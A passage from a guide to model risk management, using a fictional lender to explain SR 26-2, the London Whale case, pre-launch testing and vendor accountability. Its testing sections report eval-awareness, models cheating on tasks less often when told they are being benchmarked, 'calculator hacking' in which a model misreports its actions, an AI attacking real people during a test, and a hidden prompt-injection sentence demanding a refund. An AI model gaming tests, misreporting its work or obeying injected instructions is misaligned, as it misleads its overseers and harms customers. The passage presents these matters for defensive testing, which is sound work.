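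A survey that asks managers which models they use will miss both groups. The lender would learn more by asking which decisions depend on a score, ranking or text that software produced. It should also search its software contracts and expense claims, where a monthly chatbot subscription may appear under office supplies.

Comparing two separate searches also gives a rough estimate of how many models both missed. Suppose the survey finds 40 models, the search of contracts and expenses finds 30, and 24 appear in both. The survey caught 24 of the 30 models in the second search, or 80%. If it caught 80% of all the lender's models, the total is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. The two searches found 46 different models (40 + 30 − 24), so about four are still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The calculation assumes that a model missed by one search is no harder to find in the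 other, which is optimistic. Both searches could easily miss a free tool on someone's personal account, so the number missing is probably higher than four.

### How SR 26-2 breaks down model risk

Once a company has listed its models, it needs to decide which ones deserve the most attention. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies distinguish between the risk that comes from how a model is built and the risk that comes from how much depends on it.

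**Inherent risk** comes from the model itself. It rises with the model's complexity and the number and importance of its assumptions, and it depends on the quality and limits of the data.

**Exposure** is how much the model's output matters to business decisions. A bank can often measure it, for example by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects.

Assessing a model's **purpose** requires judgment. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier than models that do neither.

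A model's exposure and purpose together determine its materiality. Its overall risk depends on both its inherent risk and its materiality, but the guidance gives no formula for combining them. If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may need only to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

The agencies also want banks to consider aggregate risk, which arises when models depend on one another or share data, assumptions or methods. Suppose the lender uses a second model to catch fraudulent applications that the scoring model lets through, and each model has a 5% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, both models will fail in the same year once in 400 years on average (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). But if both take income figures from the same supplier, and every failure comes from an error in those figures,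 they will fail together once in 20 years on average. An inventory that records where each model gets its data would reveal the shared supplier, which the bank would not discover by reviewing each model separately.

### Ranking three of the lender's models

The lender's third model forecasts how many lunches the staff canteen will sell. A data scientist built it as a side project, using a neural network with 200 inputs, including the weather and school holiday dates. The lender rates each model from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and uses the higher of its exposure and purpose ratings as its materiality, because under SR 26-2 either one can justify closer oversight.

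| Model | Inherent risk | Exposure | Purpose | Materiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 2: several hundred decision trees, but the lender controls the data | 3: 200,000 applications a year | 3: controls losses and decides who gets a loan | 3 |
| Complaints | 3: a very large language model that the provider can change | 2: 12,000 letters a year | 2: drafts letters that staff check | 2 |
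| Canteen forecast | 3: a neural network that nobody can follow | 1: a few wasted lunches | 1: catering | 1 |

The scoring model comes first even though it is the simplest of the three. In a framework for its examiners, the OCC (2026) says that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

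The lender should rank models by materiality first and use inherent risk to decide what sort of review each one needs. Multiplying the two scores can give misleading results. The scoring and complaints models would tie at 6. If the lender then replaced its scoring model with a readable three-rule list, the inherent risk would fall to 1 and the product to 3, the same as for the canteen forecast. A validator could read the three rules in minutes and use the rest of the review to find out which applicants they refuse.

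A model's risk rank can change when it is put to a new use, even if the model itself is unchanged. If the lender allowed the complaints model to pay refunds of up to 200 without approval, it could pay out as much as 2.4 million a year on 12,000 complaints. Its purpose would also change from drafting to deciding. The owner should therefore have to report any new use before it begins, and a periodic review like the one Erpenbach proposes could catch unreported uses.

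### Expertise, independence and standing

Ranking a model as high-risk is of little use unless it leads to a review that can change the model. Under SR 11-7, effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. SR 26-2 replaces these with expertise, independence and standing.

At the lender, expertise means the validator knows enough about credit models to notice, for example, that the training data contain no refused applicants. Independence is doubtful if the validator's bonus depends on the launch date, whatever the organization chart shows. Standing is easiest to judge from past reviews. If validators examined 30 models over two years and no launch was ever delayed, restricted or cancelled, it is more likely that nobody was required to act on their findings than that every model was excellent.

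The new guidance puts less weight on formal separation. Under it, the quality of a validation depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Orrick notes that the previous guidance went into detail about reporting lines, pay and authority to challenge developers. The change helps a company with five data scientists, which cannot set up a separate department to check them. But it also gives outsiders less to verify, since an auditor can see who reports to whom much more easily than whether a review was rigorous.

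Validation has three parts in both documents. The review of conceptual soundness covers the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies accept that interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. If the scoring model predicted 500 defaults among 10,000 loans and 620 borrowers defaulted, the validator has to find out whether the economy worsened or the model was wrong. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

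Banks normally validate a model before first using it. SR 26-2 allows exceptions, such as for an urgent business need, if the bank tells the relevant people about the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. JPMorgan's experience in 2012 is a good reason to question claims that a model is needed urgently.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on trades by its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. The trader at the center of the affair worked in London and was nicknamed "the London Whale" because the positions were so large. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the events in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

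The trades involved credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. JPMorgan limited its risk partly by capping value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on no more than one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the office's positions helped push the whole bank over its VaR limit for four days. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the limit, and staff expected a new model to lower the VaR estimate.

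The bank approved the new model at the end of that month. The office's VaR fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not halved their positions. The portfolio's net face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of the year.

JPMorgan's own inquiry, published in January 2013, found that the model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the correct answer would be 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. The inquiry concluded that this mistake probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR. It may not explain the whole fall in VaR, because the new model also used a different method.

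The analyst who built the model had never built a value-at-risk model before. The bank's model reviewers were specialists and recognized that the manual process was prone to error, but they ran only limited tests against past results.

The reviewers were formally independent because they belonged to a separate group. But the analyst worked for the office that had breached its limit, and that office pressed for quick approval. Everyone involved knew that approval would end the embarrassing breach.

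The clearest gap was in the reviewers' authority. They wanted the office to automate the spreadsheets, but it had still not done so when the losses mounted, and nobody withdrew the model. Other warnings had no more effect. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in four months. When another measure showed a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year, a risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". In May the bank went back to the old model and raised its reported average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

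Good guidance and a separate review group did not stop JPMorgan from approving the model less than ten months after SR 11-7 was issued. That gives some support to SR 26-2's emphasis on rigor over structure. But reviewers who reported to the trading office would have found it even harder to reject the model.

A company should be especially careful with a model change that makes a number look better when it is about to break a limit. If the lender's predicted losses exceeded the board's maximum and the data scientists then proposed a version that predicted losses a third lower, the lender could run both versions for three months and apply the limit to the higher figure. The delay would hurt the lender if the new version was right, but it would remove the incentive to change the model instead of the lending.

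### Who and what the American guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Orrick, the old threshold was $1 billion. The guidance may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models or unusual activities. The consultancy CRA (2026) reports that some model risk professionals were relieved by the focus on material models, while others worried about the treatment of vendors' models and the omission of generative and agentic AI.

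The guidance itself is not enforceable, but the agencies can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or operate in an unsafe or unsound way. The head of the American Bankers Association thanked the agencies for practical updates (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

The guidance's most disputed limit is a footnote that excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the footnote, a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for anything outside the guidance. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

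The American Banker article agrees that rigid use of SR 11-7 was slowing the careful adoption of language models, but objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. It warns that when several agents work in sequence, one agent's error becomes the next one's input. Under SR 11-7 each model had an owner and a validator, but a chain of agents may have nobody responsible for the final result. The article predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents, even without guidance.

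Defenders read the footnote differently. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the technology is changing too quickly for any fixed framework, but that banks must still govern it. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* calls many model risk principles a good starting point. It suggests using continuous monitoring and automatic cut-offs to compensate for having less certainty before launch.

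Supervisors have begun asking banks about AI anyway. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that examiners were raising AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes questions and risk tiers that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published in September. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that a group of attorneys general urged Congress that month to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

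The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4 with the framework mentioned above, announced in its *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework is meant mainly for generative and agentic systems, and classifies them by their possible consequences, how much they do on their own and how closely people supervise them. Morrison Foerster stresses that it creates no new expectations for banks. A bank can therefore see what an examiner might ask without knowing which answers would be good enough.

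The agencies' reason is a good reason not to prescribe how to validate a language model, since a detailed test written in 2026 could be useless by 2028. It is a weaker reason to leave such models out of the inventory, because a bank can record who owns a system, what it may do and how to switch it off regardless of how the technology works. SR 26-2 does not prevent a bank from doing this, and the lender should list its complaints model with its scoring model.

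### Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada have not followed the American approach to AI. *SS1/23* (2023), from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets out five principles. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. *PS6/23* (2023) limited the final policy to firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. According to JD Supra, firms should rank models by materiality and complexity, and their model inventory should help show how models depend on one another.

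SS1/23 has applied since 2024. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) amended the policy in April so that firms with such permission now also assess their stress-testing models against it. Firms that receive permission for the first time have 12 months to comply. Lagan sees the change as a real tightening, though mainly an extension of what well-run banks already do.

When staff keep correcting a model's output by hand, Britain's PRA expects the firm to check whether the model itself is flawed. This check would be useful at any company. If the lender's loan officers had raised the scores of self-employed applicants every month for a year, the lender should repair the model rather than keep treating each correction as a separate exception.

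In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, describes the British principles as neutral about technology but deliberately written to include factors relevant to AI. Breeden told Parliament in April that the bank intended to build on them during 2026. The PRA (2025) had already discussed with 21 firms, in October 2025, how to apply them to AI.

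Canada's Guideline E-23 has the widest reach, covering insurers and trust companies as well as banks. According to the law firm DWW, the previous version applied only to models that produced quantitative estimates, while the new one applies to any model that "processes input data to generate results". That would include a language model that drafts letters. Institutions complained that the definition was too broad, but the supervisor, OSFI, deliberately kept it broad. OSFI says it did give them more time than the 12 months it first planned, choosing a date of May 1, 2027 after they asked for three years.

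| | SR 26-2 (US) | SS1/23 (UK) | E-23 (Canada) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Current since April 2026 | Current since 2024, amended in April 2026 | Final, but not effective until May 2027 |
| Mainly for | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Firms allowed to use their own models to calculate capital | Federally regulated banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies |
| Generative AI | Excluded | Principles neutral about technology | Within the broad definition of a model |

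A bank that operates in all three countries could find that its complaints model falls under the Canadian guideline but not the American guidance. Keeping one inventory based on the broadest definition would be simpler than keeping three.

### Using the method outside banking

Most of this carries over to a retailer or a hospital group, which also needs to know what models it has, which ones matter most and who can object to them. But SR 26-2 defines model risk by its financial consequences, so a model that screens job applicants would look unimportant if it cost little to run and its mistakes cost the company nothing, even though those mistakes could harm applicants. An ordinary company should therefore also consider harm to people when it rates a model's purpose, and a risk of serious harm should be enough by itself to raise the model's rank.

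Outside banking, there may be no examiner to ask for the inventory, so it can go out of date without anyone noticing. One remedy is to tie updates to something the company already has to do. For example, the finance department could refuse to renew a software contract until the owner has confirmed the inventory entries for any models in the software.

Independent reviewers are harder to find in a small company. A data scientist from another team has the expertise and is fairly independent, as long as the two teams do not simply approve each other's work. A consultant may know more, but will probably want to be hired again. Neither has any authority unless an executive promises in advance that a serious objection will stop the launch until someone has answered it in writing. This promise is easy to make, and staff will learn whether the executive meant it the first time a launch is at stake.

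## Setting the tests a model must pass before use

People will argue less about whether an objection is serious enough to stop a launch if they have already agreed on what the model must achieve. The most useful tests for this purpose examine only the model's outputs. Staff give it realistic cases and count the errors. A manager doesn't need to understand how the model works to say which errors matter, how many would be too many and whether the count was fair.

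Suppose the lender is deciding whether its complaints model should draft the replies that staff now write. The scoring model would need the same steps with different numbers.

### Purpose and the cost of errors

The product manager for complaints bases the tests on the purpose recorded in the model inventory, which is drafting replies for staff to check and send. Any other use needs its own test.

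The lender then defines each kind of error precisely enough that two people reading the same draft would usually agree on whether it contains one. A serious error is a false statement about the customer's account, rights or refund that could cost the customer money. Suppose each serious error that reaches a customer costs the lender 600 on average in compensation and extra work, while each draft saves 6 in staff time. The saving disappears if one letter in 100 contains a serious error (6 ÷ 600 = 1%). This leaves out the customer's own losses, so the executives set the limit at 0.1%. They apply the limit to the drafts before staff check them, because nobody knows yet how many errors the staff would catch.

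A useless model could meet this limit, because drafts containing only a promise that somebody would look into the matter would have no serious errors. The lender therefore also requires that staff be able to send at least 80% of the drafts with only minor changes.

### Fixing the limits before seeing the results

The lender should write down both limits, the number of tests, and the method of counting before anyone runs the model. Otherwise, people who want the launch can adjust the standard to fit the result. JPMorgan's reviewers were under pressure to approve the new value-at-risk model because everyone knew that approval would end an embarrassing breach.

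Researchers guard against this by preregistering their studies, recording their hypotheses and scoring rules before they look at the results. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI preregistered a test of their forecasts of how often GPT-5.4, then a new ChatGPT model, would misbehave in 20 ways. They expected their forecasts to be more accurate than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. The forecasts were more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but no more accurate on the preregistered measure, an average across all 20. If the researchers had chosen the measure afterwards, they could have presented the 11 categories as a success.

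Repeated attempts can also let a model that should fail pass by chance. A model that makes a serious error in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 test complaints without one. If the lender tries ten such models, each on a fresh set of 300 complaints, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The lender should therefore record every attempt, including the failures. If the executives decide that the limit was wrong, they can change it, but they should record why and test again on unused complaints.

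### How many tests are enough

Suppose the model drafts replies to 300 past complaints and the graders find no serious errors. If the true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean result in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model passes all n tests, statisticians usually treat an error rate as reasonably consistent with that result if it would give a clean run at least 5% of the time. When error rates are small, the highest such rate is close to 3 ÷ n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, the true rate could still be about 1%. The lender currently handles 12,000 complaints a year, so that rate would mean 500 bad answers over 50,000 complaints, or roughly four years' work. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests, and even that rate would allow up to 50 bad answers in 50,000.

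Statisticians call this 95% confidence because a model with an error rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 tests at most about 5% of the time. The probability that this particular model's error rate is below 1% may not be 95%, because it also depends on how good such models usually are.

The lender can allow a few errors if it runs more tests, as long as it chooses the combination in advance.

| Serious errors allowed | Tests to support a rate below 1% | Tests to support a rate below 0.1% |
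|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 475 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |

A test that allows no errors can reject good models. A model with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the lender's limit, would make at least one error in 3,000 tests about 78% of the time. Grading 3,000 drafts at five minutes each also takes 250 hours. A company that has time for only 300 tests should tell its board that it has evidence for an error rate below 1%, which may be enough for some uses.

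The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- The test complaints are a random sample of the complaints the model will receive in use.
- One error does not make another more likely. If 100 of the 300 letters concern the same billing fault, the lender has done closer to 200 tests than 300.
- The graders notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the 1% becomes 2%. The lender can check this by slipping in some drafts with known errors.
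- The model, its instructions and the data it can read stay the same after the test.

### Testing on realistic cases

The lender can meet the first assumption most easily by using its own past complaints. Williams and colleagues tested a similar method on ChatGPT. They took a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Other models then graded the replies for misbehavior. After the new model's release, the researchers graded real conversations in the same way and compared the rates of misbehavior.

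Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, which was accurate enough to show which problems were common and which were rare. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live one.

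The lender should therefore run its tests with the same instructions, customer database and document formats that the model will work with once it is in use. If a quarter of complaints arrive as scanned letters and the lender tests only typed ones, the results will not cover that quarter. The OpenAI study had a similar gap because it excluded conversations with attachments.

The test cases should also come from a later period than the cases used to build the system. For the scoring model, the data scientists could train on loans made up to 2023 and test on loans made in 2024. A random sample from the training years would share the same economic conditions and make the model look more reliable than it is. For the complaints model, the lender should test on letters that arrived after staff finished writing the model's instructions, because staff will have adjusted the instructions to suit the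 letters they had already seen.

An error-free result overall may be weak evidence about a small group. If 30 of the 300 complaints came from self-employed customers, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10% on the error rate for them. The lender needs 300 complaints from self-employed customers to support the same 1% limit for that group, so it may have to select extra cases deliberately, which it should report separately from the random sample.

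### Models that score alike but behave differently

Two models can get the same score in testing and behave differently in use, even if the same people built them the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many different models that do equally well on data kept out of training. Arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set the model's starting weights, determine which of these models the company gets.

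They illustrate the problem with a simulated epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D

Here β is how fast the disease spreads, and D is how many days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, so a test on that data cannot distinguish them. But the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%.

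D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in practical systems. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test photographs, the models were right 75.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

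Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more in accuracy on pictures from a type of camera missing from their training than on the standard test. Ten models for classifying skin conditions also differed from one another in their accuracy on particular skin types, although chance could explain the differences for all but one of the types examined. All 100 versions of a language model identified whom a pronoun referred to with between 96.0% and 96.5% accuracy, yet some relied much more than others on gender stereotypes about jobs.

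These models are old and much smaller than today's. But D'Amour and colleagues also found the problem in a larger image model pretrained on 300 million pictures, so size alone did not remove it.

The solution is to test directly for each behavior the company needs. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds of stress test, which the lender could adapt. It could compare the model's error rates across groups of customers. It could test the model under different conditions, for example on complaints from a month when a system failure caused an unusual number of letters. It could also change one detail in a letter, such as replacing an English name with a Polish one, and check that the draft still offers the same remedy.

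The lender also has to repeat these tests whenever it retrains the scoring model or the provider updates the complaints model, because the new version may have the same overall score as the old one but treat self-employed customers differently.

### Comparing the model with simpler methods and current practice

A model's error rate is hard to judge until the company knows how well the alternatives do. For the scoring model, the comparison should include the best interpretable model the data scientists can build. For the complaints model, it should include letters that staff write themselves and perhaps a set of standard templates.

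The comparison has to be blind. The lender can mix staff letters with model drafts, remove the signatures, and give the documents to graders without telling them which are which. Otherwise, graders may forgive a colleague for a mistake they would count against a machine, or assume that a fluent draft is correct.

Small samples can mislead here too. Suppose the graders find six serious errors in 300 staff letters and three in 300 of the model's drafts. The model seems to make half as many serious errors, but if the two were equally reliable, chance would split the nine errors at least this favorably to the model about a quarter of the time. Larger samples would help the lender decide whether the difference is real.

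The lender should also test the model and the staff review together, because customers will receive drafts that staff have checked. If 1% of drafts contain a serious error and staff catch 80% of these, 0.2% of letters will still contain one. The lender must measure the catch rate in a test where staff do not know which drafts contain errors.

### Unusual and hostile inputs

A random sample contains few strange letters, so the lender has to add some, such as a letter about a customer who has died, one that makes two unrelated complaints, or one meant for another company. The right output for many of these is a note asking staff to deal with the letter.

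Some people will also try to manipulate the model. A customer could hide a sentence in a complaint telling the model to ignore its instructions and confirm a full refund. Testers should try many versions of this, including instructions in tiny print, in another language or inside an attachment. They should also try to make the model reveal another customer's details.

The share of these attacks that succeed does not estimate how often the model will fail in ordinary use, because the testers chose the hardest cases they could think of. Williams and colleagues forecast whether problems would become more or less common by replaying ordinary conversations, and compared these forecasts with tests built from prompts that had previously caused misbehavior. In the 13 cases where a problem's frequency changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction of change right 12 times. The tests got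 it right 7 times, about as often as guessing would.

Hostile tests are still necessary because they find failures that ordinary samples miss. According to the OpenAI paper, a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. Attackers repeat whatever works, so the lender should treat even one successful attack as a fault to fix. The most reliable fix may be a control outside the model. If the model can read only the file of the customer who wrote the letter, no wording can make it reveal another customer's file.

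### What published benchmarks measure

The provider will probably offer scores on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a method of marking the answers. These scores take little effort to use because somebody else has already run the tests. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same as a model's capabilities.

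*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank the models in a similar order, but the rankings from safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly.

BBQ, a common test of bias, may also measure how well a model reasons. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that this cannot be determined. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias score that companies publish when they release a model, so a provider could report that its model had become less biased when it had mainly become better at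 reasoning.

If the lender uses a language model to grade drafts, it should have people check a sample of the grades. In the study, benchmarks that used a language model as the judge tended to rank models alike even when they were supposed to measure different things. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which supports having a second limit on usefulness.

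A benchmark that agrees only weakly with others may still be good. Desai and colleagues point out that safety may have several aspects, which different tests capture. But a buyer who sees only one score cannot know which aspect it covers.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from major research conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half came with evidence that they measured what they were said to measure. Reusing old questions also increases the risk that a model has already seen them in training. The lender can use public benchmark scores to choose which models to try, but its decision to launch one should depend on how the model performs on complaints the lender has received.

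### Models that recognize a test

Tests rely on a model behaving the same way in testing as in use, which language models do not always do. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) notes that models often recognize when they are being evaluated and occasionally change their behavior in response. More broadly, several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

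Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

Recognizing a test does not always improve a model's results. Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its performance substantially. A wrong description had the opposite effect from a correct one. A model may therefore do poorly because it misjudged what the testers wanted.

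A small experiment suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line added to the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. The added line also hinted at what the test measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the apparent purpose of a test matters more than being in one.

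Companies should not excuse a model's bad behavior just because it appeared to think the situation was unreal. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in later simulations, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the test. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

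Realistic tests reduce the problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labeled at least 98.9% of the cases in each traditional test set as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The lender's past complaints are also hard to recognize as tests unless staff give them away, for example by numbering the letters "TEST-001" onward or sending them all with the same customer's file.

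### Recording who accepts the remaining risk

Even a good set of tests leaves some risk, and a named person has to accept it. Suppose the lender's results look like this:

| Test | Limit fixed in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in 3,000 past complaints | None | 1 |
| Drafts that staff could send with minor changes | At least 80% | 86% |
| Serious errors in 300 complaints from self-employed customers | None | None |
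| Serious error rate compared with staff letters | No higher than staff | 1 in 3,000 drafts; 8 in 1,000 staff letters |
| 200 hostile letters | No false promises and no other customer's data | 2 false promises of a refund |

The model has failed two of its tests. With one serious error in 3,000, the true rate could be as high as 0.16%, or about 19 bad drafts a year. The executives may still decide to go ahead, because staff make serious errors far more often and will check every draft. But they should record that they relaxed the limit, rather than describe the result as a pass. The two false promises are easier to deal with, because the lender can change the model's instructions and repeat the tests, using new hostile letters as well as ordinary ones in case a fix for the first set doesn't work on others.

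The record should name the executive who accepted the risk and quote the reviewers who objected. It should also state what nobody tested, such as letters in other languages, and the lender should keep those letters away from the model. The lender could set the decision to expire after six months, or sooner if the provider changes the model, so that it does not become permanent by default. If a customer later receives a false promise, the lender can check the record to see whether it had accepted that risk or overlooked it.

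### What NIST and ISO leave to the company

Two well-known frameworks can help a company organize this work. The first is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The second is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard first published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures a company uses to run its AI, and an outside body can certify that a company meets those requirements.

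| | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary standard with certification |
| What it calls for | Identifying and measuring risks, deciding how to treat them and documenting what remains | Assessing risks and effects on people, defining how to verify and validate systems, internal audits and management reviews |
| What the company decides | How much risk to tolerate, which measures to use and what result is good enough | Its own risk criteria, the number and type of tests, and the pass mark |

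*Approaches to Responsible Governance of GenAI in Organizations* (Joshi, Hassani et al., 2025) finds that most such frameworks offer broad categories of risk but little specific guidance on generative AI. Many also leave it unclear who is responsible for what. This flexibility is understandable, since a single pass mark could not suit both a canteen forecast and a model that screens for cancer. But a company that adopts either framework still has to set its own pass marks, which is the hardest part.

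NIST is also revising its framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A company that tests its models on separate groups of people because of the current framework should write that requirement into its own policy, so that the testing does not depend on the wording of the next version.

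An ISO certificate can show a customer or regulator that a company has a procedure for setting its limits. They would still have to ask what the limits are, because a lender that documented its reasons for accepting serious errors in 5% of its letters could in principle hold the same certificate as one that accepted 0.1%.

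## Assigning accountability for models supplied by other companies

A lender can set the standard a rented model must meet, but it depends on the provider to keep the model unchanged after it passes. The provider also decides what to train the model on, what to disclose and when to release a new version. The lender chooses which complaints to send to the model and what to do with its drafts, and a customer who receives a false promise will hold the lender to it. Someone at the lender therefore has to be accountable for the model, even though nobody there built it.

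### How well financial firms know the AI they buy

The most detailed recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, but only 105 completed the full questionnaire. The regulators present the results as evidence only about the firms that took part.

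Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those that firms considered highly material. While 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of systems they had developed themselves, only 24% did so for third-party systems, for which 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts.

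Firms were describing their own knowledge, so even the 77% may be generous. Relying on a vendor's word is reasonable for a canteen forecast but much harder to defend for the systems that matter most, over half of which now come from outside. Firms seem to know this, since 54% in the same survey named applying model risk management to vendors' models as a difficulty, making it the most common governance problem. DIGIT adds that 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had company-wide AI policies, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews.

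Comparisons with the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), need care because firms rated 16% of their systems highly material in 2024 and only 7% in 2026. The 2024 survey covered 118 firms, and third parties supplied a third of the AI uses they reported. Wraight puts the third-party share of high-materiality systems that year at 35%, and it rose to 53% in 2026. Yet the share of all systems that were both highly material and bought in fell from about 5.6% (0.35 × 16%) to 3.7% (0.53 × 7%). The number of such systems still rose because firms reported more high-materiality systems, but more firms also took part. A few large firms strongly influence all of these percentages, since ten of them accounted for 43% of the systems in 2026.

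The 2024 survey, which asked about understanding in a different way, found that 46% of firms only partly understood the AI they used, mainly because of third-party models, while 34% claimed a complete understanding. Those answers covered all of a firm's AI, so we can't tell from them whether knowledge of vendors' models has improved. In the earlier survey, the share of AI uses supplied by third parties was highest in human resources (65%) and in risk and compliance (64%), a department whose job includes questioning other people's models.

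### How responsibility gets lost along a supply chain

Suppose the lender buys its complaints software from a small software company. The software sends each letter to a language model built by a frontier developer, which rents its computers from a cloud company. The model then drafts a reply that promises a refund the lender's policy forbids. The developer can blame the software company's instructions, the software company can blame an out-of-date refund policy that the lender uploaded, and the lender can blame the model, and all three may be partly right.

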